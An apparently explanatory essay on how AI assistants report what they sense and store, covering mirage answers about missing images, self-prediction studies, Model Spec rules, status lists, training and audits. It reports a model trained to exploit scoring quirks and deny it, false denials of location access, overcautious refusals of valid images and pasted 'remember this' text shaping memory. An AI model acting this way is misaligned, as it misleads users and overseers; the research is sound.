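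Telling a model that the image is missing changes how it answers. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. In most categories, it was less accurate than when it received the same questions without being told the image was missing. They suspect that the model works in a different, more cautious way when told to guess, though they did not examine its internal workings.

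Other tests show that the rate varies widely. In a test reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts. It tested two models, and had trained the newer one on requests with missing content. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models blank images or images that didn't match the question, as might happen if a hospital's software attached the wrong patient's scan.

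| Test | What the model received | Answers that treated the image as real |
|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | A question and no image | Over 60% on average |
| Asadi and colleagues, with the instruction to use visual evidence | A question and no image | 90% to 100% for most models |
| OpenAI, o3 | A question about a missing chart | 87% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 with extended reasoning | A question about a missing chart | 9% |
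| Ahmed and colleagues | A question with a blank or wrong image | 45% to 88%, depending on the model |

The rows come from tests with different questions and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the models. GPT-5's 9% does not contradict the high average in the first row, because OpenAI tested one version of the model on one kind of image. The companies have since released newer models. The October 2026 results from Ahmed and colleagues show that the problem remained common, at least in open models.

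Ahmed and colleagues trace the error to how models learn. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer *A*, given a question *Q* and an image *V*. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images does worse on this measure by exactly

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

which is the amount of information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most questions about bananas have the answer "yellow", a model loses very little by never looking at the banana. In addition, ordinary training examples always come with the right image, so training never penalises a model for answering without one. The researchers suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for that question.

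### Images that make no difference

A model can also receive an image and answer without using it. Its statement "I can see your X-ray" would then be accurate about what it received but misleading about the basis of its diagnosis. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for this by running a model *M* twice on the same question *q*, with the image *x* and without it:

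- With the image: *r*₁ = *M*(*x*, *q*)
- Without the image: *r*₀ = *M*(∅, *q*)

They labelled *r*₁ mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the model, when it had no image, said that it couldn't answer or was unsure because the image was missing. If the model answered confidently both times but the responses differed, they treated the case as ambiguous.

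The label is only a proxy, because a model might examine an X-ray carefully, conclude that there is no pneumonia, and give the same answer it would have guessed without looking at it. Nobody can distinguish that model from one that ignored the X-ray by reading the answer alone.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a conversation. Using two open models, they paired slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image, where one wording had produced a mirage-like response and the other had not. In their main set of measurements, basic probes trained on these pairs gave the right label (mirage-like or not) 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the text of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The model's internal numbers therefore seem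 to contain information that the response text doesn't, although in some comparisons the probes' advantage was only a few percentage points.

Probes that compared the model's internal state with and without the image did much better, at 71% to 97%. This is less surprising given that the researchers defined the label by comparing those same two runs. The method could still be useful for a provider that can run each question twice.

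Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that a model producing a mirage may sometimes form something like a false image internally and sometimes just answer from clues in the question. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the internal signals to see whether the answers changed. Their results also don't show that a model can report these signals in words. An outside monitor might detect that an image made no difference while the assistant kept describing what it "saw".

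False claims of access also occur in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 391,000 messages in chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of its categories covers messages in which a chatbot implies access, actions or commitments that aren't plausible for it. Every participant received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. The researchers selected people who reported harm, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive such messages.

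### Do models know their own habits?

People sometimes assume that a model has inside knowledge of itself, as a person has of their own intentions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this for behaviour by asking models to predict their own results on nine existing evaluations, which measure things like lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. The 12 entries came from six companies and included three leading models run both with and without extended reasoning.

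In one evaluation, a user pushes back against a correct answer, and the researchers record how often the model gives in. The rate varies by school subject, and a model with self-knowledge should be able to predict the subjects in which it gives in most. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not show where it gave in.

Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation with measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

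| What the model received | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

More information improved the models' predictions, but asking them about themselves did not. The researchers then compared each model's predictions, made with the exact questions, against every model's behaviour. The correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. They concluded that models have a fairly good idea of how AI assistants behave in general but very little knowledge of their own tendencies.

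The models also made more favorable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On evaluations where a high rate is bad, the rates they predicted for themselves were 0.15 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior, though the results don't rule out a small improvement.

After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behaved, predictions made with the exact questions still added a little (+0.12). This may be a sign of self-knowledge, but it could also reflect careful reading of the questions. The safest models misbehaved so rarely on some tests that there was nothing to predict, and some may have recognised that they were being tested. These are good reasons not to conclude that models can never know themselves, but they give little support for relying on what a model says about itself today.

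### From habits to sensors and storage

Blandfort and Pawar did not ask models about cameras, memories or logs. Their results apply only partly to such questions, because a sensor's state is a different kind of fact from a habit.

In one respect, an assistant should be better at reporting on its sensors than on its own behavior. Software can write into the context window, in a few words, whether the microphone is on. The model then has to read this and repeat it accurately, which doesn't require self-knowledge. How often a model gives in to pressure is harder to report because it is a pattern across many conversations, and no single context window contains it.

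Unless an assistant is told how its provider stores data, it should describe that storage less accurately than its own habits. Its habits result from the model's internal settings, so some trace of them might be available to it. But a provider's decision to keep audio for 30 days or 18 months leaves no trace in the model unless somebody writes it into the training text or the prompt.

The tendency to describe AI assistants in general probably carries over. Many earlier chatbots had no location data and no memory between conversations, so a model that answers from general knowledge may well deny having either. That would fit My AI's denials. Self-flattery could also lead to denials, since "I'm not recording you" sounds better than "I am recording you", but none of these studies tested whether it does.

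Another of Blandfort and Pawar's results suggests a remedy. When models saw records of their own past behaviour, the correlation rose from +0.04 to +0.19. A different model that read the same records reached +0.28, so the useful information was in the records. The equivalent for sensors and storage is a status list, written by the surrounding software rather than the model, that shows which sensors, memory stores and logs are active. An assistant with an accurate list doesn't need insight into itself to report what is active, though it may need training to use the list properly.

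### What an assistant can support and what it can only relay

An assistant can support a statement when the evidence is in its context window. Otherwise, it can at most repeat what someone has told it, and it should name the source.

| Statement | Where the evidence is | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| "You attached a photo of a medicine label." | The context window | Support it |
| "I have a note that you work night shifts." | The context window, if the software inserted the note | Support it |
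| "There are no saved notes about you." | The memory store | Relay it from a complete list; otherwise say only that no notes appear in this chat |
| "The camera is off." | The device | Relay it from a current status list |
| "The company removes deleted chats within 30 days." | The provider's policy and servers | Relay the policy, with its date and exceptions |
| "Nobody has read this chat." | The provider's access records | Say that it can't check |

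The mirage tests show that even the first row is not completely safe. An assistant can reduce the risk by mentioning a specific detail the user can check, such as the name on the label. If the name is wrong, the user can tell that the dose may be wrong too.

The question "Are you recording me?" is hard to answer well because people may be asking whether the system is sensing, remembering or recording them. A good answer covers all three briefly and in plain language.

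In an ordinary text chat with no status list, an assistant could answer: "I've received only your typed messages in this chat, with no sound or video. The company that runs this service probably keeps a copy, but I can't see its logs or check who can read them. Your privacy settings should show how long it keeps chats." General knowledge about AI assistants justifies the word "probably", since most chat services store conversations. It would be wrong to add "and nothing else on your phone is listening", because the model has no evidence about that.

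In a voice conversation, an assistant with an up-to-date status list can give a more definite answer: "Yes. I'm receiving your voice now, and the app's status list shows that the app is saving this conversation to your account and that the camera is off. I can't check whether anyone at the company will review the recording." The assistant separates what it has received from what the software reported. If the list were an hour old, the assistant should say so, since the user might have switched the camera on since then.

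A stranger might ask someone's camera glasses whether they recorded him, just after the wearer has used them to translate a menu. The assistant could say, "I received a picture a moment ago to translate a menu, and you may be in it. I can't tell whether the company has kept a copy." The wearer might find this embarrassing, and a product designer might prefer a shorter answer. But "No, I was only translating a menu" would be a false denial, and the glasses' light may not have come on to alert the stranger either.

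An assistant can give a short answer when the facts are simple. "Yes, this chat is being saved" is enough for many people, as long as they can ask for more. A plain "No" needs much stronger evidence, because the assistant would need reliable information that no sensor was sending it anything and that nobody was keeping a copy anywhere. Few consumer services could truthfully provide that.

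## Training assistants to report their sensing and memory accurately

An assistant won't reliably give careful answers about what it senses and stores unless its maker trains it to, and the maker must first decide what a good answer is. This decision is hardest when a user asks about recording and the business running the app would rather not discuss it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

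OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. It announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the document's five core values is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how the model should use memories to understand what people want, which is a separate matter from telling people about those memories.

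In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The earlier version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) is therefore a reasonable guide to how OpenAI handles the details, though individual rules may have changed.

In that version, OpenAI wanted the assistant to be forthright about its capabilities and actions, especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, which would often include a running microphone. The assistant could normally tell users about its capabilities and tools but was supposed to keep the text of its system prompt private.

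In one of OpenAI's examples, a system prompt forbids the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions contain it. The assistant should say that it can't help with that rather than lie by answering "No", which would be a violation. OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information. It therefore permitted an outright lie as a last resort, but only to protect information that an instruction had explicitly marked as confidential.

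Snapchat's My AI, which came out before any of these rules, would have broken them. Its instruction about the user's city did not mark that information as confidential, so the rules would not have allowed the chatbot to deny having it.

OpenAI gave app developers more freedom in another example. A company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this, so it tells the bot to say it doesn't know or to deflect when users ask which model it runs on. OpenAI's approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." This is a false claim of ignorance, since the model's instructions name GPT-4. By the same logic, a developer could tell an assistant to answer "I'm not sure" when users ask whether the app saves their voices. OpenAI added that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies, but OpenAI would then have to catch the developer itself, because the model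 would already have given the misleading answer.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, is stricter on this point. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. It can decline to reveal a system prompt or to say which model a product runs on, but it should not deny being Claude. A Claude-based Fred could therefore say "I can't discuss that" but not "I'm not sure".

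Anthropic's position is better for questions about recording. A user who hears "I can't discuss that" at least knows the question is still open and can look elsewhere, whereas "I'm not sure" suggests the assistant has no more information to give.

Bystanders are a harder case. OpenAI's 2025 rule against misleading people covered third parties as well as users, but a user could override it with an explicit instruction. Someone wearing camera glasses might therefore have been able to make the assistant falsely tell a stranger that it had taken no picture. OpenAI's separate rules on privacy and illegal conduct might have prevented this in some cases. A simpler rule would be that nobody can instruct an assistant to deny that it has sensed someone who asks.

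OpenAI's examples also show that an assistant should say when it can see something only partly. When a user shows a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the assistant should say that it can't quite make out the label rather than guess that the pills are ibuprofen. When glare hides part of a document held up to the camera, it should say that it is having trouble reading the text. OpenAI counts "I can't see what you're showing me" as a violation, presumably because the camera is working and the assistant can see most of the scene.

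### Giving the model accurate facts

Rules alone can't make these answers accurate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that the Spec describes the model, which is only one part of a product that also includes features such as memory and monitoring.

A status list puts facts about the rest of the product where the model can read them. A voice app might supply one like this, refreshed before each answer:

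| Item | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | On | Device, checked 2 seconds ago |
| Camera | Off | Device, checked 2 seconds ago |
| Saved memories | 3, all included in this chat | Memory store, checked 5 seconds ago |
| Earlier part of this conversation | First 40 messages no longer included | App |
| Audio kept by the provider | Yes, up to 30 days | Policy, updated last month |
| Human review of this chat | Unknown | None |

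The "Basis" column lets the assistant distinguish a measurement from a policy. The table has a row on earlier messages because long ChatGPT conversations can exceed what the model can process, and OpenAI notes that users may not know which parts the model can still access. "Unknown" is a valid entry, because if the software left the row out instead, the model might guess.

The same approach can govern what an assistant says about its own actions. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant in which a fast model keeps the conversation going while slower programs carry out tasks in the background. Models make judgements, and ordinary code enforces them. When a user says "I usually spend forty dollars", a decision model first judges whether this is a lasting fact worth saving, unlike "Only sixty tonight", which applies only to that evening's task. If so, the software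 writes it to memory, and the assistant waits for the software to confirm the write before saying that the fact has been saved.

Jarvis treats files the same way. It builds its list of produced files only from writes that the file tool has confirmed, never from the model's account of what it wrote. It also marks a spoken answer as delivered only when the user's device reports playing all of it without interruption, so if the user cuts off a weather forecast after three words, Jarvis doesn't continue as if they had heard it.

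A version of Jarvis that watches video games gives each visual fact an expiry condition. Advice to attack may depend on a teammate being alive, so the software checks that the teammate is still alive before and during playback of the advice, and drops the advice if not. When a player asks about earlier advice, Jarvis answers from a stored snapshot and says that it shows what was on screen at the time. Entries in a status list need the same checks, because "the camera is off" can become false while the assistant is still saying it.

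Jarvis completed 192 of 278 customer-service tasks, while a rival system using the same speech model completed 29. This shows that the added checks don't have to make an assistant less useful, but the test didn't measure how often the assistant had really saved something when it said "saved". The rule is easier to apply to saving than to deleting, because a deleted note may survive in a log or a backup, so an honest assistant would say "I've removed it from your saved memories" instead of "I've deleted it".

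In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, Dai and Fan (2026) argue that a label describing the numerical settings a model runs with records what somebody configured rather than what the computer did, and that every component that passes the label along can introduce a bug. The same objection applies to any status list. A list might show the camera as off because an app sent a request to turn it off, even though the request failed. The remedy for a camera is to take the entry from as close to the hardware as possible, for example from a sensor on its power line. Server logs have no such single point to measure, so their entries will depend more on trust.

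### A training scheme using paired cases

An accurate list helps only if the model uses it. Developers could train the model to do so with pairs of cases that differ only in one entry on the list. In both cases, a user chats about a recipe and then asks, "Is this being saved?" In one case, the list shows that the app is saving the conversation, and in the other, it shows that the app isn't. A model that ignores the list will give the same answer in both cases, so it can be right in at most one. This is an illustration, not a published method.

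Training then needs a score. Let *d* be the false denial rate, *c* the false claim rate, and *r* the share of all cases in which the model declines to answer although the list contains the answer. If *D*, *C* and *R* are the penalties for each kind of mistake, and half the cases are "yes" cases, the average penalty is

½*Dd* + ½*Cc* + *Rr*

and training pushes the model to make it as small as possible. Suppose *D* = 4, *C* = 3 and *R* = 1.

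| Behaviour | *d* | *c* | *r* | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Always answers "yes" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Reads the list, with some mistakes | 5% | 2% | 3% | 0.16 |

If declining to answer carried no penalty, a model that always declined would get a perfect score of 0, and training would produce an assistant that responds to every question about recording by referring the user to the privacy policy.

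The penalties also determine how much evidence the model needs before it answers "no". Suppose an entry is hard to interpret, and the model estimates a probability *p* that the app is saving the conversation. The expected penalty is 4*p* for "no", 3(1 − *p*) for "yes" and 1 for declining. The model minimizes its expected penalty by answering "no" when *p* is below 25%, answering "yes" when *p* is above about 67%, and declining in between. A provider that wanted "I'm not recording" to be a strong assurance could raise *D*. Setting it to 20, for example, would lower the threshold for "no" to 5%.

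Balanced pairs matter because real use is lopsided. If the training data came from a product whose camera was on in only 5% of cases, always answering "no" about the camera would give an average loss of 0.20, compared with about 0.10 for the model that reads the list. Ahmed and colleagues proved for images that ignoring an input raises a model's loss only by the information that the input adds. The list adds one bit to a yes-or-no question in balanced pairs but only about 0.29 bits when the camera is on 5% of the time, so training on the unbalanced data pushes the model much less strongly to read it.

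In some training cases, the relevant entry in the list should be missing or marked "unknown". The assistant should then say it can't check, and any definite answer should count as a mistake. In other cases, the conversation should contradict the list. For example, a user might insist "I know you're filming me" when the list shows the camera is off, or paste in a fake list. Without these contradictions, the model might learn to follow the user's tone or any text that looks like a list.

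The scheme is easy to grade because the software that writes the list also supplies the right answer. But it therefore rewards agreement with the list rather than with reality. If the list leaves out a log, training will make the model more consistent in falsely denying that the log exists.

### Teaching models to notice a missing image

In the published experiment closest to this scheme, Ahmed and colleagues found that ten open models often answered questions about blank or mismatched images, and tried to correct this through training. They prepared 3,000 questions and showed each one with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same subject area, and a wrong one from a different area. For a question about a chest X-ray, these could be the correct X-ray, a black rectangle, another patient's X-ray and a page from a document. The model had to answer when shown the right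 image and decline when shown any of the others. An earlier stage had trained the model's image-processing component to match each question with its correct image.

On 1,000 new questions, the share of blank and wrong images that models treated as valid fell from 45–88% before training to 3–18% after. It fell in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. Ahmed and colleagues believe all these figures are somewhat too high, because their automatic judge flagged more answers than human annotators did.

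They then retrained one model with different subsets of the examples, leaving out the earlier stage, to see which ones mattered.

| Training examples | Treated a blank image as valid | Treated a wrong image from the same area as valid | Wrongly declined a valid image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
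| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

Training only on correct images made the model worse than it was before. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions barely helped, because the images in those examples were still valid. Only examples that changed the input while keeping the question the same taught the model to check its input. This is good evidence for building training pairs that differ only in the status list, and against relying on general training in modesty.

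The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the method also declines valid images. In four runs of the full method on the same model, which differed only in their random starting point, it declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, and the runs that accepted the fewest bad images tended to decline the most valid ones. One run on a second model accepted only 2.9% of bad images but declined 44.3% of valid ones.

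These refusals can mislead users. The trained model's standard response is that the image "does not show what the question is asking about", which is false when the image does show it. If a patient sends a clear photograph of a medicine label and gets that response, it is close to a false denial of sensing. The formula above would count it in *d* or *r*, depending on the wording, so a provider could not hide such refusals by reporting only the drop in false claims.

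After training, providers can adjust the balance between declining valid images and accepting bad ones. Making one trained model slightly less likely to begin an answer with a refusal cut the share of valid images it declined from 29.2% to 10.0%, but raised the share of bad images it accepted from about 6% to about 10%. Instructing the original model to decline when unsure worked less well, as it accepted 7% of bad images but declined 38% of valid ones.

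A missing image is harder to detect than a line of text reading "Images attached: 0". Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same area, such as another patient's X-ray, which the model could catch only by examining the picture closely. A model trained on status lists would not face this difficulty, so its error rates might be much lower, though no experiment has yet shown this.

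### Training models to admit what they did

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that other researchers have used to train models to report on their own conduct. In its confessions work, OpenAI trained models to give a separate account of their behaviour after the main answer. The reward for honesty in that account did not depend on how well the model had done the task, so admitting a shortcut did not lower the task score. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. In self-report fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, which also made the models more likely to admit hidden goals that other training had given them.

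Both methods change the same weights that produce ordinary answers, which could in theory make the model perform worse. Dietz and colleagues therefore put the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers, so it can't affect the answer. The software then turns it on and inserts a prompt for a review, and the model writes an assessment that ends in "pass" or "fail".

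They tested this on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system and to deny doing so. One such quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations.

| Reviewer | Caught answers that exploited a quirk | Cleared honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupted model, asked directly | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
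| The corrupted model with the honest adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model could judge only from the text, so the adapter's large advantage suggests that it used information inside the corrupted model. In some reviews, the adapter named the quirk the model had exploited. The results slightly overstate performance because the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four review prompts.

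This approach could catch an assistant that contradicts its own context window. If My AI had the user's city in its context and denied knowing it because of an instruction, an honest reviewer reading the same context could flag the denial. The reviewer could not catch a false claim about a server log that the model had never been told about. In the researchers' design, users never see the review, so a provider would have to decide whether to correct the answer, warn the user or keep the finding private.

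### A model that can tell its own precision

Dai and Fan built a sensor into the model rather than only giving it a label. The sensor detects numerical precision, which is how finely the computer represents each number the model uses. The same model might run with 32-bit numbers on a server and 2-bit numbers on a laptop, where it makes more mistakes. When they asked an unmodified Qwen3-1.7B about its precision, it answered that it had none. When it had to choose among nine formats, it was right 11.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

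Their sensor works in three steps:

1. A special marker near the start of every conversation contains numbers that round differently in each format, so that the rounding itself produces one of nine distinct codes.
2. An added component copies the code to every later position in the conversation.
3. Newly added neurons, the only part that the researchers trained, turn the code into words when someone asks about precision.

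The original model's weights did not change, except those for the previously unused marker. On 72 new questions in six languages, the modified Qwen model named its format correctly in 3,125 of 3,128 trials (99.9%), and a modified Llama-3.2-3B did so in 3,095 (98.9%). Neither model's accuracy in mathematics changed significantly.

The training used two techniques that would suit a status list. One was asking the same questions in several formats, so that only the code could determine the right answer. The other was running the model in one format while giving it the code for another, and rewarding the answer that matched the code. Without these swaps, the neurons learned incidental numerical traces in the training simulator, and the model misreported a third of the formats in the real software.

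Dai and Fan also checked that the answers came from the sensor. When they silenced the sensor, the models could report only the coarsest formats. When they replaced the sensor's code with another, the answers changed to match the new code in 86% to 87% of trials, excluding the coarsest format. These checks are a much stronger test than a high score alone because they rule out lucky guesses and clues in the questions.

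The sensor works only within narrow limits. The models mostly misnamed formats they hadn't seen in training, and each type of hardware or software needed its own calibration. Some widely used files mix several formats, which made the answers unreliable, and the models couldn't detect when this happened.

The method also depends on precision changing every calculation the model makes, whereas keeping a recording changes none of them. A model might one day have a built-in check of this kind for some entries on a status list, such as whether an image reached it, but it will always need outside information to report on logs and human review.

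### Would the training carry over to new situations?

A provider that trains an assistant on thousands of paired cases about cameras and microphones would want the assistant to be equally accurate about a new kind of memory, or about a sensor added next year. The evidence on whether the accuracy would carry over is mixed.

Some results on cases left out of training are encouraging. Dietz and colleagues trained one version of their adapter without any examples of exploiting scoring systems, and it caught 96.3% of the exploits. Ahmed and colleagues left out one of ten subject areas at a time, such as chest X-rays, and tested the model on the missing area. It accepted 9.0% of bad images on average, almost the same as the 8.5% for a model trained on all ten. In self-report fine-tuning, training models to admit small factual errors also led them to admit hidden goals, which differ from the training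 examples much more than the test cases in the other two studies did.

But the same experiments include failures. Training on blank images did not help a model with wrong ones, and Dai and Fan's models could not name unfamiliar formats. As OpenAI acknowledges, such failures can occur because a model produces the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. For instance, an assistant might learn to say "yes" whenever a list contains the word "active", and then fail when a new app writes "enabled".

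Anthropic has found similar problems with alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training and test situations were very different. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

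These findings suggest that paired cases are necessary but may be too narrow by themselves. They teach the assistant to use the list, which it could misread even if it understood why privacy matters. But an assistant that reads the list perfectly may still not think to mention a picture it took of a bystander. Material explaining why people need accurate answers about recording might help with omissions like this, and in situations that no pair covers.

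Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's updated rules is that several considerations already settle the answer in many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A training set in which the user, the developer and the list all point to the same answer would have the same weakness.

A provider could test for narrow learning by leaving one sensor or memory store out of training, as Ahmed and colleagues did with subject areas. If an assistant trained only on cameras, microphones and location is also accurate about saved notes, it has probably learned to read the list. If it isn't, the provider will have to retrain it for every new feature.

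### Who decides what the assistant may admit

The provider writes the rules, the status list and the penalties, and a truthful answer can drive customers away. Someone who hears "Yes, and staff may review this conversation" might close the app. A provider could avoid that loss without training the model to lie, either by leaving human review off the list or by setting *R* to zero so that the assistant always declines. Publishing the list's contents and the error rates would make such choices visible.

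OpenAI has made commitments that limit this to some extent. It says it will never use system messages in its own products, including ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles. It also says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or time spent in the app. These commitments don't specifically mention recording, and outsiders can't see all of the system messages. OpenAI encourages other developers to follow some of its transparency principles but doesn't require them to.

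OpenAI's 2025 rules gave developers wide latitude, partly on the theory that overly restrictive apps will lose out in an open market. Competition may correct restrictions that users can notice, such as a shopping assistant's refusal to discuss refunds, but it works badly against hidden recording because users can't leave an app over something they haven't discovered.

Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A company investigating fraud, for example, may not want its assistant to tell a suspect that staff are reading the chat. The assistant can decline to answer, but if it declines only when the answer is "yes", its refusal reveals the answer. OpenAI's "delve" example avoids this because the assistant would refuse whether or not the word was in its instructions. In the fraud case, the assistant would tell every user, suspect or not, that it can't comment on human review.

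Withholding a fact from all users also keeps it from innocent ones, so developers should do this only for the few facts that need it. Whether a microphone is on right now is rarely one of them, and if an assistant refused to tell anyone, many users would reasonably assume it was on. A workable rule would let developers limit how much detail the assistant gives and withhold particular facts from all users alike, but would never let them make it answer "no" or "I'm not sure" when the true answer is "yes".

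## Auditing whether signals match what a system does

An assistant that repeats its status list is only as accurate as that list, which the provider writes. To check a signal, an auditor has to compare it with the system's real state, either by setting that state or by measuring it from a source the signal doesn't rely on.

### The known-state test

The basic test takes four steps:

1. Put the system in a state that the auditor controls and can confirm, for example with the camera running or with a planted fact in memory.
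2. Observe every signal at that moment, including the lamp, the screen, the memory page and the assistant's own answer.
3. Note whether each signal matches the state.
4. Repeat with the system in the opposite state, and count false denials and false claims separately.

Each signal needs its own pair of rates, because a device's lamp can be accurate even when its assistant wrongly says it isn't filming. Researchers have tested smart speakers in roughly this way, by playing them dialogue without the wake word and filming their lights.

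An auditor who sees no failures has not shown that the failure rate is zero. If the true false denial rate is *d*, the chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *d* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that nobody experienced in a study. Thirty trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. Testing a camera light to the 1% standard takes 300 trials with the camera on, to check for false denials, and another 300 with it off, to check for false claims. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

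The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. An auditor could have covered the light on Meta's glasses before each of 300 recordings, seen the camera refuse every time, and never discovered that a wearer could start recording and cover the light a second later. Varying the device, the software version, the battery level and the order of events is better than repeating one trial 300 times. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a finding of "zero events" depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them. An auditor who checks a lamp once a minute will miss most one-second failures.

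### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

An auditor can be sure that a camera is off by cutting its power, but nobody outside a company can do the same with its servers. The auditor can give the provider something to store by speaking to an assistant, but cannot ensure that the provider stores nothing. Finding a copy would disprove the statement "we keep no recordings", but a search that finds none can't confirm it, because a copy may be somewhere the auditor didn't look.

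*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a method for making claims about a system checkable. Before anyone looks at the evidence, a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We don't keep your voice" fails this test. A checkable version might be "In March, version 3 of the app deleted the audio of every voice request within 24 hours", together with a list of the logs needed to check it.

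The verdict is then "contradicted", "supported" or "undecidable". One authenticated exception contradicts a claim about every request, even if other records are missing. Supporting such a claim requires evidence that the records cover every request and that each request complied.

Zhao proves that a company's own records cannot provide that support if the company could have left something out. Suppose it hands over a log of deletions. The log might be complete, or a server might have saved a second copy without logging it. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. The auditor needs a record that the company doesn't control and that would show every copy.

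An auditor may need complete records even to show that a system's behavior contradicts a claim about it. In a teaching example, Zhao imagines a firm that promises human approval for every email its agent sends outside the firm with an attachment. One such email has no matching approval, but the firm lost that hour's approval log when it moved its storage. The right verdict on that email is "undecidable", because someone may have approved it. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault, which prevents a company from quietly benefiting from gaps in its own records.

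### Planting facts in five assistants

An assistant's memory is easier to test than a provider's logs, because an auditor can plant a fact and later ask for it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, including birth date, blood type, income, illnesses and drug use. They used software to run about 3,800 sessions with the five assistants in June and July 2026.

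If an assistant says that a user likes pizza, it may be remembering or guessing, so the researchers chose rare but plausible facts, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult. They rejected identity numbers with obvious patterns and used an older language model, GPT-2, to check that the values were hard to predict.

The researchers planted the facts in two ways. In ordinary chats, the invented user mentioned them while asking for help with an email or a budget, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the second condition, the user pasted in a document containing phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. This tests whether an assistant mistakes words in a document for a request from its user. The share of attributes stored rose from 40% in ordinary chats to 65% in the second condition for Copilot, and from 31% to 47% for Claude.

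To test the memory pages, Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history and left the saved memories in place. They then compared each page with the answers to direct questions of the form "Do you remember my blood type? If yes, tell me exactly."

| Assistant | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes given in answer to direct questions | Gap, ordinary chats | Gap, pasted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
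| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 points | 34.9 points |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 points | 42.2 points |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 points | 18.1 points |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0 points | 3.6 points |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 points | 28.9 points |
| Mean | 20.7% | 41.9% | 21.2 points | 25.5 points |

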